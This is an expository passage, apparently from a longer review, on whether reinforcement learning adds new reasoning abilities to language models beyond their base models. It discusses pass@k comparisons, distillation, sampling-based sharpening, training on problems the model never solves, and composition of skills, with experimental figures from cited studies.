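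Another explanation is the difficulty of the training problems. Kim and colleagues sorted MATH training problems by how often Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved them in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the average pass rate by 36.6 points on problems the model had solved 65 to 128 times, but by only 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times. If a problem has a pass rate of 2/256, eight attempts will all fail 94% of the time, and GRPO then provides no learning signal for that problem. Easier problems in the same batch still change the weights, which may make correct solutions to the hard problem even rarer.

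Kim and colleagues conclude that training improves performance on easier problems at the expense of the hardest ones. Their evidence for the loss on the hardest problems is weak. On MATH-500, 16.7% of the problems that the base model had solved one to four times went unsolved after training. But if the counts from one to four were equally common, about 14% of those problems would go unsolved in a fresh set of 256 attempts by chance alone. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) provides better support for the claim. In its controlled study with 3,000 prompts, the model stopped solving problems that the base model had solved only rarely when it was trained with ordinary GRPO. Holding the model close to its original behavior on those prompts preserved the rare solutions.

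Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs. From the fifth epoch to the last, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts at the start, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had previously solved.

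Their explanation is that most updates go to problems that pass@256 already counts as solved. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the pass rate is probably around 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. Further training on such a problem can't raise pass@256 but still makes the model's answers less varied. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Their algorithm doesn't subtract the average reward of the eight attempts, so eight failures still produce an update that makes those wrong answers less likely.

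They built a method on this idea that gives nearly all the weight to problems with few or no successes. On AIME 2025, the base model had a pass@256 of 53.3% (16 of 30 problems), GRPO lowered it to 46.7% (14), and the new method raised it to 63.3% (19). On the three other tests, the new method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to lower pass@256. The evidence that the new method made more problems solvable is weaker, because a model with a 0.2% pass rate on a problem fails all of 256 attempts 60% of the time and may succeed in the next 256 without having changed.

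### Sharpening the base model without training

Repeated attempts show that a base model sometimes finds the right answer, but someone still has to pick it out. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) improves the base model's answer on a single attempt without a checker or any training. The method raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to 1, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

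Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, but the results can differ greatly. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. A has one possible continuation, and the complete answer has a probability of 0.4. B has three possible continuations, and each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power favors the single most likely answer, so A is chosen 84% of the time. Low-temperature sampling applies the same exponent to the first token's probabilities, which are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so A is chosen just 16% of the time.

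Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, because there are too many possible answers. Karan and Du approximate them with a standard sampling method called Metropolis-Hastings:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares how likely the model finds the old and new versions, and accepts the new one with a probability that depends on the comparison.
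4. After ten such attempts, the model goes on to the next block.

On MATH-500, this took almost nine times as many tokens as writing one answer normally.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
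| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

The sampling program receives no rewards or demonstrations and contains nothing specific to mathematics or programming, so any ability behind its score gains must already have been in the base model. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, it is a short program that adapts a model to many tasks at once. It also keeps the answers varied. On MATH-500, its pass@k stayed above GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k.

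Some of the comparisons favor the method. GRPO training used only MATH problems, so HumanEval tested the trained models on a different subject, and GRPO barely improved Phi-3.5-mini even on math. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampling at low temperature alone gave about two-thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH-500. That model had probably also seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining, and sharpening would make memorized solutions more likely.

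A later paper, *Power-SMC* (2026), describes a sampler that runs 7 to 40 times as fast as the original and matches or beats it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

Sharpening the base model has not carried over well to harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared it with the sharpened base model. On MATH-500, sharpening raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO raised it to 84.4%. The 71.1% baseline already used sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On AIME 2024, sharpening scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for normal sampling and 16.7% for greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token. On AIME 2025, sharpening beat normal sampling but only matched greedy decoding.

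Sharpening helps only if correct answers are more likely than wrong ones. If a correct solution has a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.3, raising both to the fourth power cuts the correct one's share of their combined probability from 40% to 16%. The base model probably ranks its answers less well on AIME problems than on easier ones. Sharpening also raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% under an 8,192-token limit. Reinforcement learning gets evidence about correctness from the checker, but sharpening has no checker.

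### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

To locate the remaining gain, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side on 120 AIME problems. When the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, which was enough to raise pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, or 90% of the gain from full training.

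The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start the same way produced part of the gain, raising its score to 13.2%. The trained model's later choices were harder to imitate. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening but used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, the score was only 14.7%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut the score to 4.5%.

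In a separate run with many more attempts, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found with older models. The two models combined did better than either alone.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
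| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the combination led the trained model by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. The interval for its lead over the base model just included zero. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer gave only 61.5%, so the advantage came from combining them within an answer.

The trained model's choices seem to have helped the base model with problems that neither solved often, so training may have added more than reliability despite the tie in the last row. The trained model's pass@k curve understates the value of these choices because it also reflects the variety lost in training. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the choices amount to new reasoning, since the base model might have made the same ones with enough attempts.

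The experiment also shows that training can change a model's writing much more than success requires. An average combined answer had about 6,200 tokens, of which around 250 were borrowed. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording. The −log₂ p figure measures the smallest change that makes a model succeed, and the actual change in its writing may be many times larger.

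### Distillation raises the whole curve

Yue and colleagues also looked at *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model. The distilled version's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do.

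The two methods supply very different amounts of information. DeepSeek reportedly used 800,000 answers from R1. Even if each answer carried only 100 bits that the student could not predict, the answers would supply 80 million bits in total, about 15 times the 5.3 million bits of reward in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. Those bits also came from a model that had solved many problems the student could not.

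To test which part of this material matters, Kim and colleagues trained a model on R1-style answers, using only questions that the base model already sometimes answered correctly. Accuracy on one attempt improved, but pass@k at large k did not, and the model did worse on the hardest problems. DeepSeek's distilled model improved on both measures. Kim and colleagues infer that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge, not just a better style of reasoning. But DeepSeek's model was also trained on far more data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of new knowledge from the effect of more data.

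Another experiment by Kim and colleagues complicates the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct answers, and its MATH-500 score rose from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they trained it on correct answers from the RL-trained model instead, its score reached 74.2%, close to the RL-trained model's own 74.8%. The base model evidently learned something from those answers that it did not learn from its own. Kim and colleagues say that it could not produce such answers before. A more cautious reading is that it produced them too rarely for any to appear among the eight or fewer correct answers per problem that the team used.

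*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure that uses pass@k to find problems a model can barely solve or cannot solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The procedure raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The teacher supplies information that rewards alone would not, so the rise in pass@256 does not show that reinforcement learning was responsible.

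### Larger models and tool use

Most of these comparisons used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs on math, and some researchers argue that longer runs give a different result. To address model size, Yue and colleagues included in their NeurIPS slides a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a mid-2025 model that they describe as near the frontier. Its base model also caught up at large k, but one test of a model from mid-2025 can't settle what happens in the strongest models today. Yue and colleagues also state their conclusion more cautiously in the slides than in the paper, writing that current reinforcement learning in the open-source community "may not yet deliver" the kind of discovery that AlphaGo made in Go.

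The kind of task may matter more than the size of the model. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested tool-using agents, varying both the number of attempts and the number of steps allowed in each. On tasks that required combining several steps, the RL-trained agent's lead over the base model grew as k increased, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in math. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training data made the agent worse at large k.

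Zhai and Shao attribute the difference to the agent's own exploration during training. Tool use also lets an agent read information that was never in its weights, and a wrong early step can keep it from seeing what it needs. Repeated attempts may help a base model much less than they do in math, because each attempt has to get a whole chain of steps right. If an agent chooses each of ten steps correctly 30% of the time, it is about 17 bits from certainty and would need around 170,000 attempts on average for one success. Raising the rate for each step to 90% would leave it about 1.5 bits from certainty. A widening gap at 256 attempts could therefore come from the same kind of reliability gain that pass@k seems to reveal in math, spread over more steps.

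## Reinforcement learning on tasks the base model never solves

Comparing many attempts by a base model with a few attempts by its trained version works only if the base model sometimes succeeds. If the base model fails every time and the trained model solves the problem reliably, training seems to have taught it something. Yet plain GRPO shouldn't produce this result, because it learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls such a problem "zero-hit".

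When the base model never solves a task, researchers reward partial success, start with easier problems, train for much longer on a wide range of tasks, or train on related tasks in the hope that the skill carries over.

### What zero successes prove

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed with more attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, note that a language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small. If its pass rate on a problem is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is just under 3/n. If all n attempts fail, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the pass rate is below about 3/n.

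| Failures in a row | Highest plausible pass rate | Least distance from certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 8.4 bits |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 11.4 bits |

Sampling settings can also prevent the base model from producing a solution it could otherwise reach. Wu and colleagues used the same 95% cutoff as Yue and colleagues, which excludes the least likely tokens. If a solution depends on a token with a probability of 1% that falls below the cutoff, the model can't produce that solution during the test, even though choosing the token takes only 6.6 bits.

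### Partial credit

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether partial credit can get training started. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, into a small programming language. Each robot carries a tape of colors. A program can remove a color from the front of the tape and choose its next step based on that color, or add a color to the end. In a family of problems called HAS, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Sun and colleagues invented the syntax, so no model could have seen it in pretraining.

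Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 HAS test problems in 128 attempts at each. For a single problem, 128 failures leave a pass rate of up to 2.3% plausible. With 12,800 failures across all 100 problems, the average pass rate was probably below 0.023%, or at least 12 bits short of certain success.

The team then trained the model on 742 other HAS problems, with 16 answers to each of 48 problems per step. When only programs that passed every unit test earned a reward, the model made no progress. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. After the team switched this model to the pass-or-fail reward, its pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly. The final model solved all the test problems.

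Partial credit probably worked by making complete successes just common enough to learn from. At 768 answers per step, even a pass rate of 0.01% produces a success about every 13 steps, and GRPO can learn from a group with one success.

The rewards in the 450 steps before the breakthrough carried little information. The model wrote about 346,000 programs in that time, and their rewards would carry about 500 bits at a pass rate of 0.01%, or about 28,000 bits at 1%. But the model didn't need a large body of facts, because the prompt explained the whole language. A correct program followed from the prompt, much as good chess moves follow from the rules.

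This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model reliable at something it almost never did before, but weaker evidence that the underlying idea was new to the model. Checking whether a sequence contains a pattern is a standard programming exercise, and the model may have known how to do it in other languages. Sun and colleagues argue that being limited to two kinds of operation requires different strategies, but they didn't test how much of the old method the model reused.

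With partial credit on PREPEND, a harder family in the same language, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and no program ever passed them all. A program can pass some tests in ways that don't lead toward a full solution, such as by rejecting every tape.

### Learning from failed attempts

Even without partial credit, failed answers contain some evidence that plain GRPO ignores. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for differences among failed answers that might show which problems the model was close to solving. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 problems for ten steps and found that its earlier failed answers showed more uncertainty in their opening part on problems it soon solved than on problems it kept failing.

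When every answer in a group fails, their method penalizes the answers by different amounts, with the largest penalties for those whose uncertainty is most concentrated in the first fifth of the text. They reason that the model can more easily change course where it was still undecided. The method raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025, equivalent to three and two more problems out of 30, respectively.

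Chance may explain many of the sudden changes in the study. A problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded, so a problem with a pass rate near 1/64 can easily switch between solved and unsolved without any change in the model. Training was restarted twice from the same checkpoint, with only the random sampling varied. In the run labeled "good", an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went the other way. In the "bad" run, the figures were about 118 and 103, a larger net gain.

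### Easier problems first

Training on easier problems can make success on harder ones common enough to reward, but only if the easier problems teach the right skills. Sun and colleagues trained their model on three basic kinds of Manufactoria problem, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on the family that required programs to recognize patterns of colors. It made little progress on HAS after training on the other family, which required programs to read the colors as a binary number and compare it with a threshold, such as 27.

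Finding a suitable intermediate task can therefore take a lot of knowledge about the target. The developer supplies that information, but a count of rewards leaves it out.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) describes a method that takes problems the model can't solve and rewrites them in simpler forms, so that some attempts earn a reward. For example, random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time on a multiple-choice version with four options. The rewards would carry information about the problem, but some would reinforce lucky guesses.

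*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a puzzle that existing methods for hard problems failed to solve. The model has to find a path from the center of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its ten branches, each ten steps long. The task is convenient for testing how far training on easy cases carries over to hard ones, because it needs almost no outside knowledge and researchers can generate easier versions automatically.

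### Controlling what the model saw in pretraining

With most models, nobody outside the developer knows which skills the pretraining data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. They built each problem from a known chain of arithmetic operations and set it in a story, such as one about animals in a zoo. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

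The pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO separately on problems from four ranges of difficulty.

On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whatever range of problem lengths it used. On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the model had trained on. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't produce such gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability only at the model's "edge of competence". They also conclude that Yue and colleagues found no gains at large k because pretraining had already covered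 their test problems well.

As with the ten-step agent tasks, the gains on longer problems could still come from performing familiar steps more reliably. If training raised a model's accuracy on each operation from 70% to 90%, its pass@128 on a 20-operation problem would rise from about 10% to almost 100%.

A second experiment tested how much a model must already know about a subject. The team pretrained models on problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting and on varying amounts of two-operation problems in a second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve long problems there. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

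The model therefore needed some basic knowledge of the setting but no examples of long solutions in it. A 1% share of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens, which is not a small amount.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, in which the model learns from written solutions to problems at the edge of its ability before reinforcement learning starts. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. This fits Millidge's suggestion that mid-training brings the model to the point where it can earn rewards.

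### Longer training on varied tasks

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find new abilities by training for longer. According to Wu and colleagues, it starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. It uses GRPO with several changes meant to keep the model exploring. One is a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, which the developers periodically replace with a newer one so that training can continue.

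ProRL's developers reported that this training expanded what the model could solve, especially on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems. Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed ProRL, tested the claim with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The table shows seven of the 15 puzzle types they report.

| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Many attempts | Base, many | ProRL, many |
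|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, hard set | 12.0% | 96.0% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0.0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph coloring, 20 points | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| arc_1d (transforming rows of digits) | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| boxnet (answers as structured lists) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
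| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% | 88.0% |

The dice puzzles show that testing with only a few attempts can be misleading. The base model solved none of them in four attempts, 2% in eight and all of them in 8,192. On graph coloring with 20 points, it went from 0% to 90.1% and was still improving, so it might have caught up with ProRL if given more attempts. The most persuasive gain is on boxnet, where ProRL's lead grew from 7 points to almost 15.

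Some of the original difference came from answer format. The base model often gave a correct answer in a form the checker rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters. The ProRL model had been trained on Reasoning Gym problems and generally used the required format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker accept more forms before running their own tests. Without these changes, an assessor could mistake knowledge of a format for a new reasoning skill.

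### Problems gained and lost

Averages can hide which problems a model learned to solve and which it stopped solving. Wu and colleagues therefore compared each trained model with its starting model problem by problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. They used 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per problem, except for OLMo-2, where they used 256. The last two columns give the newly solved problems as a share of those the starting model had failed, and the problems no longer solved as a share of those it had solved.

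| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | Gained, share of failed | Lost, share of solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
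| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2 1B, math only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Wu and colleagues call this an "invisible leash", meaning that reinforcement learning makes existing successes more reliable but cuts off access to others.

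The raw counts somewhat overstate the imbalance between losses and gains, because the starting models had far more problems to lose than to gain. Version 2 of ProRL lost 3.6 times as many problems as it gained, but its starting model had solved three times as many as it had failed. Chance also moves borderline problems in both directions, so gains and losses would be about equal if training changed nothing. ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains are clearly too uneven to be due to chance alone. Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains could be due to chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if training had no effect.

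Rewarding correct answers doesn't have to cause such losses. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k never falls under an ideal update, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor. But real training changes weights that all problems share, so making one solution more likely can make another less likely.

Supervised fine-tuning expanded coverage more than reinforcement learning did. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same math data set with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and gave each model 256 attempts per problem. On OlympiadBench, the supervised model solved 49 problems that the base model had not and failed on 25 that the base model had solved. For DAPO, the figures were 25 and 61. DAPO had higher single-attempt accuracy on Minerva, at 40.8% against 36.0%. As with distillation, the extra information in the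 written solutions may explain the wider coverage.

The choice of training problems also affects the balance between problems a model newly solves and problems it can no longer solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that as a model trained only on hard problems, its pass@128 rose steadily on problems the base model had failed. Its overall pass@128 fell, mainly because it lost the ability to solve problems it had solved before.

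### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve a new kind of problem by combining skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeats, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. It generated worked answers with the definitions available. The team then removed the definitions and trained it on the worked answers that were correct, so that it had to remember what each name meant.

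In the next stage, one copy of the model trained by GRPO to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another, as in func_16(func_15(x)). It received rewards only for correct results. A second copy went through several rounds of supervised training on its own correct answers to the same problems. A third trained by GRPO on single functions only. The tests used functions that the team had kept out of this stage.

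| Training after the single functions | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Supervised training on successes, two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| GRPO on two functions | 64% | 27% |

GRPO on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%. The model had never trained on chains that long, so the gain didn't come simply from memorizing particular combinations. Its accuracy still fell by about half with each extra function, so it hadn't fully mastered composition.

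The two methods differed greatly here, while Xiong and colleagues found almost no difference on math when both used fresh answers. But *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar gap on another artificial task with known pretraining data. Supervised training on successes brought early improvement and then stalled, while the model trained with reinforcement learning went on to solve problems that the base model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

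Yuan and colleagues also gave their models up to 1,024 attempts. On tasks with one or two functions, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. On tasks with five functions, the trained model's lead widened from 4 points to about 25. Yuan and colleagues call this clear evidence of a new skill, but greater reliability at each step can also widen the lead, as in the 20-operation example.

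The errors are better evidence. Before GRPO training on two-function problems, more than half of the model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the composition, for instance by working out only one function. After training, this error disappeared, and the most common mistake was getting an individual function wrong. The model had changed how it approached the problem, not just how accurately it carried out each step.

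The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown scored about 17% on problems with three numbers. Training on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training that included two-function problems raised it to 35%. Neither kind of training included Countdown problems. A model that had learned composition but not basic Countdown failed completely.

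### When composition fails to appear

Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on separate math skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed two together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training gave the models no incentive to combine skills. This explanation matches their own result for GRPO on single functions.

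*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. In its experiments, reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five algebra problems only if earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. Without those examples it didn't help, even though the model could do each part. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning started on long chains, where the model may have had no successes to learn from. Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two, which their base model sometimes got right.

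A reward for the final answer can also lead a model to settle on the wrong combination. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives an example in which choosing the right subtask at each step always earns the reward, but always choosing the wrong one earns it half the time. If the base model rarely chooses correctly, one correct choice among many wrong ones brings no clear advantage, and training can converge on the wrong method. A base model that chooses correctly more often at the start learns the right one.

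Programs may be easier to combine than mathematical arguments. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, using problems with one complication each, such as gravity or a moving box. After training, the model passed 60% to 70% of tests on several new pairs of complications, up from almost none. They think this worked because a program can join two pieces of code without a new idea. The model still passed almost no tests that required a different kind of insight, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

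### Is a new combination a new skill?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. Their experiment meets this definition almost by design, but someone who counts only the individual functions as skills would say training taught the model nothing new.

Neither extreme is very useful. Any computer program is a combination of a few basic instructions, so if combinations never count as new skills, a model that knows those instructions already has every programming skill. If they always count, every new problem a model solves is a new skill.

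It is more useful to ask how much the model had to find out for itself. In the string experiment, the problem named the functions and their order, so the model only had to learn to apply them from the inside outward, a rule that takes few bits to state. Llama had almost certainly seen nested function calls in pretraining, and the first stage, which used only single functions, may have taught it to ignore nesting. GRPO may then have restored the old skill. Testing the model with a prompt that explained the order of evaluation would help settle this, because by Greenblatt and colleagues' definition a model already has a skill if a reasonable prompt elicits it.

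Finding the right combination is much harder than carrying it out. If a problem gave only the starting string and the result, and the model had to find the right sequence of ten functions from a set of 25, there would be 25¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 46 bits. The HAS problems are closer to this case, because the model had to design the program itself. A model that learns to search such spaces well has learned something beyond its basic operations, even if it already knew every operation.

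### Frontier systems

The largest trained model in Wu and colleagues' problem-by-problem counts has 14 billion parameters, and the cleanest experiments on composition use artificial tasks. Frontier systems are much larger and train on a far wider range of problems, often with tools. Zhai and Shao found a growing lead for tool-using agents, which suggests that the math results may not carry over to frontier systems.

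Frontier systems have also begun to solve problems that no one had solved. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model can't have memorized the proof from its training data, because no proof existed.

The proof doesn't show which stage of training supplied the ability to find it. Reinforcement learning may have taught methods that the base model lacked, or it may have taught the persistence to combine techniques learned in pretraining. To find out, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and computing budget. Even 1,000 full attempts without a success would be hard to interpret, because the base model's chance of success on each could still be as high as 0.3%.
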